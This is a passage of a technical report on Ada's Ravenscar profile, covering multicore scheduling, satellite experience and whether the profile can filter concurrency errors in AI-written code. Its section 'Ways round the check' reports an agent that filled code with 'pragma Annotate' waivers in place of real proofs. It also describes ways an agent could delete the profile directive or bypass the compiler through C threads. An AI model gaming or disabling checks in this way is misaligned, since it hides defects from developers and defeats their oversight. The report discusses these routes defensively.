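Burns and Wellings, in *A Schedulability Compatible Multiprocessor Resource Sharing Protocol*, designed MrsP so that the usual response-time equation keeps its form. Only the cost of using a protected object changes:

```text
e_k = P_k × c_k
C_i = W_i + sum over objects k that task i uses of n_ik × e_k
R_i = C_i + B_i + sum over higher-priority tasks j on the same core of ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ × C_j
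```

Here c_k is the longest time that one call spends inside object k, and P_k is the number of cores with tasks that call it. W_i is the execution time of task i outside protected objects, and n_ik is how often it calls object k in one activation. The blocking time B_i is the larger of the run-time system's longest non-preemptible stretch and the largest e_k among objects shared by a task of lower priority than task i and a task of equal or higher priority on the same core.

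The multiplier is the number of cores, not the number of tasks. A task that is spinning or inside the object runs at the object's ceiling priority on its core, so no other task on that core can join the queue.

In the example of Fast, Middle and Slow, suppose that Slow moves to core 2, and that Fast and Slow each call their shared object once per activation, for 3 ms each time. Their execution times of 5 and 35 ms already include these calls. Two cores use the object, so each call now counts as 2 × 3 = 6 ms. Fast's C becomes 2 + 6 = 8 ms and Slow's becomes 32 + 6 = 38 ms.

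| Task | Core | R on one core (ms) | R on two cores (ms) | D (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Middle | 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Slow | 2 | 79 | 38 | 100 |

Slow gains much from the second core, but Fast and Middle gain nothing, because Fast may now spin for 3 ms where Slow could previously block them for 3 ms. Slow could block Middle only once per activation, whereas Fast may spin every time it runs. If Middle's execution time were 13 ms instead of 12, Fast would run twice before Middle finished, and Middle's response time would be 29 ms on two cores, compared with 26 ms on one.

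The cost grows if tasks on further cores call the same object:

| Cores that use the object | Cost of one call (ms) | R of Fast (ms) | R of Middle (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 34 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | 40 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | Misses its 40 ms deadline |

Most protected operations are far shorter than 3 ms, so the effect would normally be smaller in real programs. The formula is also pessimistic. *New Schedulability Analysis for MrsP* (Zhao, Garrido and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a task calls an object three times and other cores can delay it only five times, yet the formula includes six delays. The paper's analysis instead counts the possible calls from each core.

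Moving a task also takes time, about 8 microseconds in Burns and Wellings's prototype on a four-core Linux computer. Zhao and colleagues found that this delay can cancel the benefit when operations are short, as guidelines say protected operations should be. MrsP also fits Ravenscar poorly, because its tasks change cores during a run, which GNAT's restricted run-time system does not allow.

### Deadlock between locks

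On a multicore processor, nested calls between protected objects can deadlock, which ceilings prevent on a single processor. Suppose `Latest.Get` calls `Counter.Add`, and `Counter.Reset` calls `Latest.Put`. Both objects have a ceiling of 15, so every call passes the ceiling check. On two cores, the logger can be inside `Latest` and waiting for `Counter` while the pressure task is inside `Counter` and waiting for `Latest`. Ticket order doesn't help, because each task is already first in its queue. Both tasks spin at priority 15 forever, so lower-priority tasks on the two cores stop too.

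Burns and Wellings recommend numbering the objects and allowing a task inside one object to call only objects with higher numbers. An Ada team could use the ceilings as these numbers, since the run-time check already rejects a call to an object with a lower ceiling. The team itself would have to rule out calls between objects with equal ceilings. Ruiz writes that the static execution model prevents deadlocks "by construction", but this is too strong for programs with nested calls across cores unless the team adds such an order.

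A single lock for both objects would also prevent the deadlock, but some calls could take longer. In an example by Burns and Wellings, tasks on two cores call an outer object that calls an inner one, and tasks on two other cores call only the inner one. With separate locks, a call to the outer object takes at most 2c₁ + 6c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the times spent inside the outer and inner objects. A single lock reduces this limit to 2c₁ + 2c₂ but raises the limit for the other two tasks from 3c₂ to 2c₁ + 4c₂.

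The simplest protection is to keep each protected object on one core where possible. Ada 2022 lets a programmer assign a protected object to a core, and GNAT can then use its single-core version, which needs no lock.

### Proposals for the language

The real-time Ada workshops have discussed multicore extensions for years. In the workshop papers in Ada Letters (2013), Burns, Wellings and Malik proposed a multiprocessor profile called TTF-Ravenscar, and Lin, Wellings and Burns made a proposal on resource sharing. Lin (2013), in *A Flexible Multiprocessor Resource Sharing Framework for Ada*, argued against building a single protocol into the language. Burns and Wellings wanted at least a first-come, first-served queue for spinning tasks, and MrsP as a new locking policy if trials went well.

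The Ada 2022 definition of both profiles still names only `Ceiling_Locking` and sets no order for spinning tasks, so a team has to consult its vendor's documentation before it can bound the wait. One likely reason is that researchers have not agreed on a protocol. *FRAP* (2024) introduced one with adjustable spinning priorities, and *LEFT-RS* (2025) proposed a lock-free design after reviewing six earlier protocols.

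### Slower because of the neighbours

Tasks that share no data still compete for hardware. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) models the Raspberry Pi 4, whose four cores share a second-level cache, a bus and main memory. It identifies all three as sources of interference, along with each core's private first-level cache. Any data in a private cache must also be in the shared one, so when another core's data pushes an item out of the shared cache, the private cache loses it too.

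A program on other cores can make a task up to ten times slower, even when the task has its own core and its own section of the shared cache. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) reports this result from an experiment on Arm's Cortex-A57 and Cortex-A72, the latter being the Raspberry Pi 4's processor. The program flooded one bank, a part of the cache that can serve only a limited number of requests at a time. There was no slowdown when the task and the program used different banks, so the bus was not the cause.

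That experiment was a deliberate attack, and ordinary programs on the other cores should slow a task less. But a worst-case bound has to cover whatever the other cores might do. In the two-core example, Middle can run for up to 24 ms, twice its assumed time, and still meet its deadline. With a tenfold slowdown, it would take 120 ms.

An analysis tool could assume that every memory access suffers the longest possible delay from every other core. Pinho warns that such bounds can be so pessimistic that most of the processor sits unused. Khelassi and colleagues propose measuring how much pairs of tasks slow each other down and using Linux to keep the worst pairs from running at the same time, which gives up some of the parallelism. They also trained a model to predict slowdowns from a program's instructions, with 72 per cent accuracy. It never underestimated the slowdown in their matrix multiplication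 tests, but those tests are weak evidence for a safety bound.

### What aviation authorities ask for

The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) sets out one acceptable way to satisfy the US airworthiness rules. It is not binding, and neither is its European counterpart, EASA's *Use of multi-core processors* (2022). The FAA's guidance applies to chips with at least two active cores that run software at level A, B or C, the three most demanding of five levels.

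Applicants should identify every interference channel, which is any property of the chip or its software through which tasks could disturb each other, and verify that their countermeasures work. They should also show that the software, with everything running at once, never needs more memory bandwidth or other shared resources than the chip can supply. Manufacturers keep many of the chip's internal mechanisms secret, so the FAA considers tests on the real chip in its final configuration more likely to find errors than simulation. If no software is above level C and the safety analysis does not require strict separation between programs, applicants may skip the interference analysis, though this restricts how they can verify the software.

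The guidance assumes that tasks stay on their cores after start-up, which suits both profiles. Ruiz adds that GNAT's single-core and multicore run-time systems differ in only 15 places, so a vendor can reuse most of its certification evidence. Each core on a 64-bit Arm chip has its own timer, but on a chip with one shared timer, such as the LEON3MP, the run-time system needs another lock, and the engineer has to include that lock in the analysis.

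Ruiz leaves shared caches, and devices that access memory directly, to the application designer. Neither profile therefore covers the kind of interference behind the tenfold slowdown, although with a fixed assignment the designer at least knows which tasks can run at the same time. Some designers may prefer a hypervisor, a layer of software that separates programs. It contains faults better, but the team must also certify the hypervisor and include its overhead in the timing analysis.

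## How have the profiles worked in practice?

Run-time systems built for Ravenscar are small and fast, and their developers have published size and speed figures. Engineers have also written satellite software under the profile. The fullest account is of GOCE, a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite whose software design took more work than its developers expected. Most of this evidence comes from people who built the software, sold the tools or promoted the profile. None of the accounts below compares defects or effort with those of a similar project in full Ada, so they cannot show whether Ravenscar reduces either.

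### The size of a run-time system

The most detailed size figures date from shortly before Ada 2005. Ruiz's *Mission-Critical On-Board Software Using the Ada 95 Ravenscar Profile* described a run-time system that AdaCore and the Technical University of Madrid built with ESA funding. It ran on the ERC32, then ESA's standard spacecraft processor. Ruiz, who worked at AdaCore, compared it with the Open Ravenscar Kernel (ORK), the university's earlier open-source system for the same processor.

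| | AdaCore's system | ORK |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code in Ada | About 1,000 lines | About 1,500 lines |
| Kernel code in assembly language | Under 400 lines | About 500 lines |
| Memory for a simple program with tasks | About 10 KB | About 175 KB |

The memory figures leave out the tasks' stacks and the table that directs interrupts to their handlers.

Both systems implement Ravenscar, so the drop from 175 to 10 KB does not measure what the profile saves. The kernels differ by only about 600 lines, so most of the saving probably comes from the library code around them. Ruiz reports that ORK duplicated code and data from GNAT's own library, whereas the newer system includes only the library units that a program uses. The 10 KB version also leaves out parts of sequential Ada. For example, a procedure cannot handle an exception, and any exception runs a single last-chance handler, which cannot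 resume the task. A larger version restores ordinary exception handling and text output, but Ruiz does not give its size.

Under the profile, the program text lists every task, so the compiler can reserve memory for all the tasks and their stacks in advance, and the build fails if the computer has too little.

The developers ran the more than 1,200 tests from the standard Ada conformity suite that apply to a Ravenscar program on a board without an operating system. They added tests of their own, and Ruiz reports that together the tests executed every Ada statement in the run-time system at least once. This is good evidence against simple mistakes, but weaker evidence against faults that depend on exactly when an interrupt arrives. Model checking of kernels can detect some of those faults.

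GNAT's newer run-time systems can support either profile, but AdaCore gives Jorvik's overhead as percentages, so its measurements do not update these sizes.

### The time its operations take

In 2005, Vardanega and colleagues timed ORK against RTEMS, a general-purpose real-time operating system that supported full Ada tasking. They used the same version of GNAT for both and ran them on a simulated 14 MHz ERC32.

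| Operation | ORK (cycles) | RTEMS (cycles) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead of an interrupt handler | 1,028 | 6,829 | 6.6 |
| Delay before the handler's first statement | 893 | 5,002 | 5.6 |
| Entering and leaving a protected object without entries | 534 | 2,467 | 4.6 |
| Lateness of a task after `delay until` | 2,835 | 7,840 | 2.8 |
| Extra lateness for each further task due at the same time | 140 | 2,240 | 16 |
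| Switching between tasks | 431 | 928 | 2.2 |

The ratio is largest for tasks that are due together, which is the case the deadline calculation has to assume. For ten such tasks, the figures total 0.29 ms on ORK and 2 ms on RTEMS. The tank's pressure task needs only 2 ms for all its work.

The comparison favours the profile but doesn't isolate its effect. ORK sets a timer for when the next task is due, whereas RTEMS checks for due tasks at a regular tick, which Vardanega and colleagues set to 1 ms. They acknowledge that a slower tick would improve RTEMS's figures slightly. They also belonged to the team that developed ORK, and nobody without a stake in either system repeated the measurements in their paper. The figures are measurements rather than upper bounds.

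Some improvements to a run-time system do not shorten the calculated response times. When AdaCore's system switches from one task to another, it saves only the groups of processor registers that the first task has used. Ruiz notes that this shortens the average switch but leaves the longest about the same, and the calculation uses the longest. The system's treatment of floating-point registers is more useful. It saves them only when another task or handler tries to use them, so the engineer can leave out the time this takes for code that does no floating-point arithmetic.

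### Designing the software for GOCE

GOCE was a satellite that measured the Earth's gravity. Holsti and Långbacka (2003), in *Impact of a Restricted Tasking Profile*, explained how they were designing the software for its main computer so that tools could verify the timing. They planned to derive execution times from the compiled code and then do a schedulability analysis. To make this possible, they added two rules to Ravenscar: a task may wait in only one place, and only one task may call each protected entry.

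Vardanega, in *Ravenscar Design Patterns*, examined their experience in detail, with help from the engineers. One of his examples is reading the satellite's on-board clock. This clock is a separate device, and the processor reaches it through a channel that several other devices share. A programmer's first attempt might look like this:

```ada
loop
   delay until Next;                  -- waits for the release time
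   Channel.Ask (On_Board_Clock);
   Channel.Get_Answer (Value);        -- waits for the device
   Latest_Time.Put (Value);
   Next := Next + Interval;
end loop;
```

The loop waits in two places, which GOCE's first extra rule forbids. Other tasks need the channel too, so several could end up waiting at `Get_Answer`, which Ravenscar itself forbids. The GOCE developers therefore split the work into four parts:

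| Part | What it does | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Starter task | Puts a request in the channel's queue | Its release time |
| Driver task, one for the channel | Takes the next request and starts the operation | A request and a free channel |
| Interrupt procedure | Passes the answer to the protected object named in the request | Nothing |
| Continuer task | Uses the answer | The answer, at its own protected object |

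If five activities share the channel, the simple design needs five tasks and this one needs eleven. The developers expected the extra tasks to use little time or memory, because a Ravenscar run-time system is light, but they were bothered by the effect on the design.

The GOCE developers complained mainly that they could no longer hide a wait inside a procedure. In full Ada, a programmer can write a function `On_Board_Time` and call it anywhere. If a later version of the hardware moves the clock behind a slow channel, only the function's body changes. Under GOCE's rules, the team must add tasks and protected objects to handle the same hardware change. The steps of one algorithm are then spread over several tasks, which the developers found harder to write and to follow. They had expected the profile to change the overall architecture, but not the algorithms.

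The timing analysis was also laborious. A requirement such as "store a new clock value within 15 ms" applies to the whole activity, so somebody has to divide the 15 ms among the tasks. The time between the starter and the continuer depends on what else is in the queue. If each operation takes up to 2 ms and each of the five activities has at most one request outstanding, an answer normally takes 2 ms but may take 10, and the engineer has to plan for 10. The interrupt procedure also found the right protected object through a pointer stored in the request, which made it harder for the execution-time tool to work out which code would run.

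Vardanega thought any design that tools can check would have these problems. In his view a safety-critical program should not hide a wait inside a procedure, since the wait affects the timing of every caller. He proposed standard patterns, including the four-part one, and more guidance on how to analyse them. He was a co-author of the York guide, so he was partly reviewing his own work, but he reported the complaints fully. He also noted that the two rules causing trouble are not part of Ravenscar, although standard response-time analysis needs something very like them.

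The developers also missed being able to use the ordinary buffer with two entries. Vardanega referred them to the buffer in the York guide, but warned that its harmless-looking `Put` operation can make the caller wait. That buffer, at least as the guide printed it in 2017, can also lose a record, and GOCE's system was required never to lose data.

Two years later, Vardanega and colleagues wrote that a steady flow of experience reports had settled whether such a restricted model is expressive enough. They cite three reports, from 1993, 1999 and 2001, none of which is about GOCE. The first predates the profile by four years, and each has an author who helped to develop or promote the profile.

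### GOCE in orbit

ESA launched GOCE in March 2009. *Weathering the Storm*, by Steiger, Da Costa and colleagues, who operated the satellite or managed the mission, describes the same main-computer software running on an ERC32. It does not mention Ravenscar, so it does not confirm that the software kept to the profile until launch. Problems with the flight software, which the paper does not explain, forced the team to spread the first tests of GOCE's drag control over two periods in May and June 2009.

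Two more serious failures followed in 2010:

- In February the software crashed three times on the main computer, and the satellite switched to its spare. The error log pointed to a floating-point operation, and investigators concluded that a random hardware fault was the most likely cause.
- In July the spare stopped sending the software's status reports to the ground. The satellite went on flying correctly, but its operators could see almost nothing. They recovered the link at the end of August after warming the computer by about 7 degrees.

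Together the failures stopped scientific work for about four months. Neither looks like a tasking fault, and scheduling analysis could not have prevented them because it assumes that the processor works.

The failures exposed two design issues that Ravenscar doesn't address. Each restart of the software could overwrite the previous error log, so investigators recovered only one log from three crashes. During the second failure, the manufacturer changed the software in orbit so that it could send reports through a small emergency channel at 1.4 bytes per second. Checking the most important reports took more than a day. The mission recovered, and ESA extended it to the end of 2012, but GOCE's record in orbit provides little evidence for or against the profile.

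### A university satellite

UPMSat-2 is an experimental micro-satellite from the Technical University of Madrid. The university's real-time systems group, which also wrote ORK, programmed it in Ada under Ravenscar's restrictions for a LEON3 processor. According to an AdaCore press release, the software was expected to be 20,000 lines long.

De la Puente, Garrido and colleagues reported in 2014 that they described the system in models, from which tools generated most of the application software. Ravenscar suits this approach because a generator can reuse a few task templates. The project therefore provides less evidence about how hard the profile is for people who write tasks by hand.

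The group ran into a difficulty similar to GOCE's when it wrote a driver for the satellite's EEPROM, a memory that keeps its contents without power. *In support of extending the Ravenscar profile*, by Garrido, Lacruz and colleagues, compares several designs for the driver against the profile's rules and uses the results to discuss relaxing the rules on protected entries. Jorvik now relaxes some of those rules.

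The project's supplier published most of the public praise for it. In the same press release, Juan Antonio de la Puente, who led the group, called the combination of GNAT and generated code a very fast way of developing reliable software. In an account on AdaCore's site, a developer credits a GNAT feature with saving a good deal of tedious coding. The satellite's computer and the one on the ground store the bytes of a number in opposite orders, and the feature converts between them. The developer would have liked better support for databases and XML. Neither source gives figures for the speed or the reliability.

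### Testing a task that never ends

Ravenscar's ban on ending tasks makes ordinary testing harder. A test usually runs some code, waits for it to finish and checks the result, but the tank's logger never finishes. Because an Ada program ends only when all its tasks have ended, a test program that contains the logger runs until something outside stops it. If the program runs several test cases in a row, the logger also carries its state from one case to the next.

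The simplest way round is to put the work in a procedure and leave almost nothing in the task:

```ada
loop
   delay until Next;
   Write_Pending_Records;            -- a test can call this directly
   Next := Next + Milliseconds (40);
end loop;
```

A test can call `Write_Pending_Records` repeatedly without starting a task, but it won't show whether the logger wakes on time or whether another task interferes with it at a bad moment. To check that, the team has to run the complete program for a fixed time, record what happens, and restart the computer for the next case. A simulator helps, and Steiger and colleagues had one that ran GOCE's real software on an emulated ERC32.

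The same arrangement gives an analysis tool a procedure that terminates, and that procedure's execution time makes up most of the task's worst-case execution time, C.

### Ravenscar in Java

Ordinary Java is poorly suited to hard deadlines, partly because its garbage collector can delay the program while reclaiming unused memory. The Real-Time Specification for Java adds areas of memory that the collector does not manage. Ravenscar-Java, which Kwon developed at York, restricts programs that use this specification so that they follow Ravenscar's rules.

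Safety-Critical Java is a later and larger project with the same aim. It organises a program as a sequence of missions. Each mission creates its tasks, runs them, and cleans up before the next begins, so the list of tasks is constant only within a mission. A Ravenscar program, by contrast, has one list for its whole life. Luckcuck, Wellings and Cavalcanti (2016), in *Safety-Critical Java*, describe three levels:

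| Level | Scheduling | What a program can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A cyclic executive on one processor | Periodic jobs |
| 1 | Fixed-priority preemptive, on one or more processors | Also event-triggered and one-off jobs, none of which may wait partway through |
| 2 | Also lets tasks move between processors | Also threads that can wait, and missions inside missions |

They consider Ravenscar about as complex as Level 1. The specification did not explain when a programmer would need Level 2, which is harder to certify, so they looked for programs that Level 1 cannot express.

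One example was an idealised space shuttle with three phases of flight and a monitor that runs through all of them. At Level 1 the monitor would have to stop and restart at each change of phase, whereas at Level 2 the phases can be missions inside a larger mission that keeps the monitor running. Another example was a train whose communication, navigation and speed control came from separate teams.

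Jobs that have to wait also caused trouble. Suppose an astronaut presses a button to fire a thruster for a chosen time, and the software must adjust the valves at regular intervals until the time is up. A Level 1 program can start a periodic job with the mission or after a set delay, but not in response to a button. A Ravenscar task can wait at an entry for the button and then use `delay until` in an inner loop, although the standard timing calculation no longer fits it. Level 1 also has no good way to wait for a slow device, so the job must either keep the processor busy while it waits or move to Level 2. A slow device also forced GOCE's developers to split their tasks.

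Luckcuck and colleagues concluded that Level 2 has no redundant features, since they had found a good use for each. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they deliberately left out one of Level 2's three groups of features, the movement of tasks between processors. Their examples were illustrations rather than reports from working systems, and finding one plausible use for a feature is a weak test of whether it is redundant. One of them, Wellings, also belonged to the group that was writing the specification and had helped to lay the groundwork for Ravenscar.

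They also found that Level 2 lacked features it needed. Teams cannot check their deadlines separately if one team's mistake can take processor time from another team's subsystem. Luckcuck and colleagues proposed giving each subsystem a budget of processor time in each period and stopping it until the next period if it uses up that budget. In their example, a high-priority subsystem gets 15 ms in every 50 and a lower-priority one gets 40 ms in every 100. If the engineer treats each subsystem as a task, the response-time equation gives 70 ms for the lower-priority one, so both budgets fit. They expected the proposal to be controversial because the run-time system would have to measure processor use. Ravenscar bans the corresponding Ada package, `Ada.Execution_Time.Group_Budgets`.

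Ending a mission was the other weak point. A mission cannot end until all its threads have ended, but the specification did not require the system to wake a thread waiting for a signal. If the signal never came, neither the thread nor the mission would end. Any task could also ask any sequence of missions to stop, however far apart in the program. Luckcuck and colleagues proposed that a request should pass up one level at a time, and modelled both versions for a program with one mission and two threads sharing a one-place buffer. The original rules gave 4,539,021 states to search and the proposed ones 249,869. Ravenscar needs no such rules because its tasks never end.

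## What would such a subset do for concurrent programs written by AI?

Ravenscar's checks work the same way on a program written by a language model as on one written by a person, because the whole text exists before anyone runs it. The compiler would reject some of the concurrency mistakes that models make but accept others, including data races and unhandled exceptions, and a team would need SPARK's proof tools to find those. The studies that measured such mistakes used Java, Go and other languages without a profile, so any claim about what Ravenscar would do for that code is inference.

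### How often models get concurrency wrong

The most direct test comes from Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, who gave 23 models 115 concurrency problems to solve in Java. They took 43 problems from a textbook and added 72 reworded variants. After compiling each program, they ran a model checker that tries the possible interleavings of the threads, within limits on depth and time. These are the results for the four best models, with errors counted on the first attempt:

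| Model | Correct at first attempt | Correct in at least one of three | Deadlocks | Races | Unhandled exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 91% | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 79% | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 74% | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 83% | 1 | 7 | 9 |

The error counts are approximate. The published totals for all 23 models are 68 deadlocks and 77 races, but the figures for the individual models add up to 47 and 71, and one model is listed with 123 compilation failures on 115 problems. With either set of totals, roughly one in ten of the programs that compiled had a race or a deadlock. The four best models were not much better than that average, though newer models may be.

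Huang and colleagues also read 115 of the programs that had passed and found 9 of them wrong. In one, two threads that were supposed to share an object each created their own copy, so they never interacted and there was no race. Four others sent wrong values between threads. Any filter that looks only for concurrency errors, Ravenscar included, can miss such mistakes.

Evidence from real projects is less precise. *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*, from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 320 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) written with AI help and 150 written by people alone. Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents* (2026) reports concurrency and dependency mistakes at twice the human rate. That category combines misused locks, wrong ordering and dependency errors, so it gives no separate rate for races or deadlocks.

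*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that concurrency accounted for 9.8 per cent of the bugs in Java code by Claude Sonnet 4, and for 1.3 to 2.8 per cent with four other models. These are shares of each model's bugs, so a model that used threads more often could have a higher share even if its concurrent code was no more error-prone.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a system for finding security flaws, with over 90 per cent of its code written with a model's help. One service froze after a few hours because several threads deadlocked on Go's locks. In another fault, several processes wrote to the same file, and the system submitted mismatched results. The developers found debugging harder because they were less familiar with code they had not written.

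### Which mistakes the profile would stop

If the same mistakes turned up in an Ada program, the profile would stop only one of them by itself:

| Mistake | Under Ravenscar alone | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Taking locks in opposite orders | Impossible with protected objects on one processor | A fixed lock order if there are several cores |
| Waiting for a signal that never comes | Compiles | Wait-for graph or model checking |
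| Data race on an ordinary variable | Compiles | GNATprove reports it |
| Unhandled exception | Compiles, and can end the task | GNATprove's proof that no run-time error can occur |
| Two tasks writing to the same file | Compiles | Review or testing |
| Threads that share nothing | Compiles | A test of the intended result |

The profile would therefore probably help AI-written code mainly by making other analyses possible. GNATprove analyses tasks only in programs that follow Ravenscar or Jorvik, and the deadline calculation needs the fixed list of tasks. A team that turned on the profile but skipped those analyses would still ship most of the errors in the table.

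Some errors in the Java study would not count as errors in Ada. Huang and colleagues print an excerpt from one deadlock report that shows two pool threads waiting for work on an empty queue. Under Ravenscar, a task with nothing to do is supposed to wait like that forever.

Embedded Computing's *Ada is a memory safe language* suggests giving a model a C solution to the dining philosophers problem and asking for an Ada translation, but reports no results. A translation that implemented each fork as a lock with a protected entry could comply with Ravenscar and still deadlock.

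### A check that does not depend on the author

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined how human review changes when code arrives faster, using data from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

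| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that engineers later reverted did not rise. He and his colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that the measure doesn't count defects or incidents. A race that appears once in a million runs would be easy to miss in such figures. The company builds web software and gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so it is very different from Ravenscar's typical users. A project that needs certification couldn't let a third of its changes through without human review, so the extra code would presumably pile up waiting for it.

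Review by another model is a doubtful way to catch this kind of error. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a program had a data race or broke one of several other rules. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, most models' ability to spot violations collapsed, though they still recognised correct programs, so as reviewers they would approve nearly everything. Asking a general coding agent for tests is not enough either, because *ConCovUp* (2026) found that such agents are poor at writing effective concurrency tests without special tools.

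The compiler applies nearly all of Ravenscar's restrictions to every unit in the build, whether a person or an AI wrote it. It gives the same result each time it checks the same code, and checking ten times as much code takes more computer time but no more reviewers.

An agent can also use the result immediately. One contributor to the forum thread *Best LLMs for ADA (SPARK)* has agents run a single command after every step to build the program, check its formatting, and run SPARK's proofs and the tests. Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz (2026), in *FM Meets AI*, generalise the idea with add-ons that let an agent list the available verification tools and run the best-ranked one for its task.

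Experiments with SPARK show that such a loop can work for proofs. Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, removed annotations that GNATprove needs from 16 programs and asked GPT-4o to restore them. Their tool could pass GNATprove's error messages back to the model for another try. It succeeded in 50.7 per cent of cases.

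By July 2026, *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) had reported a much larger result. AI agents wrote and verified security software in Ada/SPARK that runs without an operating system, including cryptography and TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web connections. GNATprove discharged 49,280 proof obligations, and the paper puts the cost of human supervision at 20 to 40 times below that of comparable verification by hand. Philipp also found that GNATprove alone was not enough, because it could not detect some of the defects.

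This is the closest tested precedent for using a profile as a filter. It supports checking an agent's work mechanically, but the proofs covered run-time errors and, for selected parts, correct results, not deadlines.

### One time limit, step by step

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an AI agent for a heater task that waits at most 50 ms for the pump's signal and then raises an alarm. The natural answer in Ada is a timed entry call. With the profile on, the build fails because the code violates `No_Select_Statements`, and the agent receives the error and tries again.

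A quick rewrite would pass:

```ada
Limit := Clock + Milliseconds (50);
while not Pump_Ran and then Clock < Limit loop
   null;                          -- keeps checking
end loop;
```

`Pump_Ran` is an atomic Boolean that the pump task sets, so there is no data race and the compiler accepts the code. But the heater task has priority 10 and the pump task has priority 8. On one processor, the pump task cannot run while the heater task is checking the flag, so every wait ends in a false alarm unless the flag was already set. The logger, at priority 5, gets no processor time for 50 ms and misses its 40 ms deadline. The timing calculation would show the missed deadline only if the engineer included the 50 ms of checking in the heater task's execution time.

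Suppose the agent instead produces the York guide's workaround, an extra timer task and two protected objects, `Flow` and `Timer_Control`. The build succeeds, and the engineer can be sure of some things but not others:

| Question | What the successful build shows |
|---|---|
| Can the program create further tasks while it runs? | No, there is exactly one more task than before |
| Can tasks deadlock while entering the two objects? | Not on one processor |
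| Could a second task call `Flow.Wait`? | Yes; the exception comes at run time, if both tasks ever wait together |
| Are the ceilings high enough? | Not known until the calls happen |
| Will every deadline hold? | Not known without execution times |
| Does the time limit work? | Not checked |

GNATprove can check for a second caller and for wrong ceilings before the program runs. Without that check, a wrong ceiling can go unnoticed. Suppose the model gives `Flow` a ceiling of 10, the heater's priority, although the timer task runs at 11. The timer's first call to `Flow` raises `Program_Error`, and without an exception handler the timer task ends, on some run-time systems silently. The heater and pump keep running because the pump's signals still arrive. The program no longer has a time limit, and if the task ended silently, nobody will notice until the pump fails.

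Execution times are still missing. The model may write "takes 0.05 ms" in a comment, but that is a guess until someone analyses or measures the code on the real chip. The timer task also waits in two places, for a new limit and for the clock. This breaks the rule of one release event per task, which the standard calculation relies on, but the compiler accepts it without a warning.

Even with correct ceilings and execution times, the program may behave incorrectly. In the guide's version, a limit left over from an earlier wait can make the heater raise an alarm too soon, even though every task meets its deadline and no variable has a race. A model that had learned the pattern from the guide would probably repeat the fault. A test would have to include two waits in quick succession to expose it.

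A model may also lack facts that are not in the program. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) reports that Theori, a security company, built 28 applications with AI coding agents and scanned them for flaws. The most common kind, at 21 per cent of findings, was unlimited use of resources, such as accepting any number of requests. Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, explained that a model needs the number of requests a service should expect, which is often not in the code.

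Ravenscar would rule out one version of this problem, a program that creates a new task for every request. But someone still has to look up the shortest time between two pulses from the tank's flow meter and give it to the model, as with Wesie's request rate.

### Ways round the check

A filter helps only if the agent can't switch it off. In one experiment at AdaCore, an agent wrote Ada that pleased the developer, who then asked it to prove the absence of run-time errors. The agent proved very little and filled the code with `pragma Annotate` statements, which mark a failed check as justified. The developer needed a couple of weeks of part-time work with the agent to prove much of the program.

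This undercuts a claim in *Do you use Artificial Intelligence for Ada coding?*, a forum thread in which a developer describes a prototype that uses the compiler as its judge. The developer says Ada's contracts give specifications a model "can't weasel around". The contracts may well be that strict, but anyone who can edit the annotations can waive the proof.

Ravenscar's restrictions are harder to waive, because Ada has no annotation that exempts a single line from them. But an agent with access to the whole project could delete the profile directive, or start threads through a C library, which the Ada compiler does not check. A sensible team would keep the directive in a file that the agent cannot change, and have the build list every call to foreign code and every justified check for a person to approve.

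### Little Ada to learn from

Models learn programming from existing code, and there is far less public Ada than Python or Java. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models on a hard set of coding tasks:

| Type of language | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Plenty of training code, such as Python and Java | 59–89% |
| Little training code, such as Lua, R and Racket | 27–84% |
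| Almost none | 0–1% |

Ada presumably belongs in the middle row, where results depend heavily on the model and the language. The same is true of parallel programming, where *From Prompts to Performance* (2026) found that models handled the widely used OpenMP much better than the rarer HPX library. Ravenscar code is only a small part of all Ada code, so models have probably seen many more select statements than suspension objects.

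AdaCore, by contrast, gives the short answer that generative AI writes Ada "quite well!" The contributor to *Best LLMs for ADA (SPARK)*, whose own test set is on AdaCore's GitHub pages, says that the leading models do "fantastically well" on the set's small problems. Both judgements come from people with an interest in Ada, and neither is about tasking.

Scarce training data also matters less when a compiler catches the resulting errors. If a model writes a forbidden select statement, the build fails and the model can try again. *From Prompts to Performance* found that minor corrections fixed a substantial fraction of the failures in its tests. But *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), which analysed 86,726 compilation and run-time errors from seven models in four languages, found that some types of error persist however often the error message is returned to the model.

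Scarce training data would do the most harm where the compiler does not catch the mistake, as with the heater's checking loop. A team could put the York guide's templates in the prompt, but it should first correct the timer and buffer templates, which both contain faults.

### Longer programs for people to read

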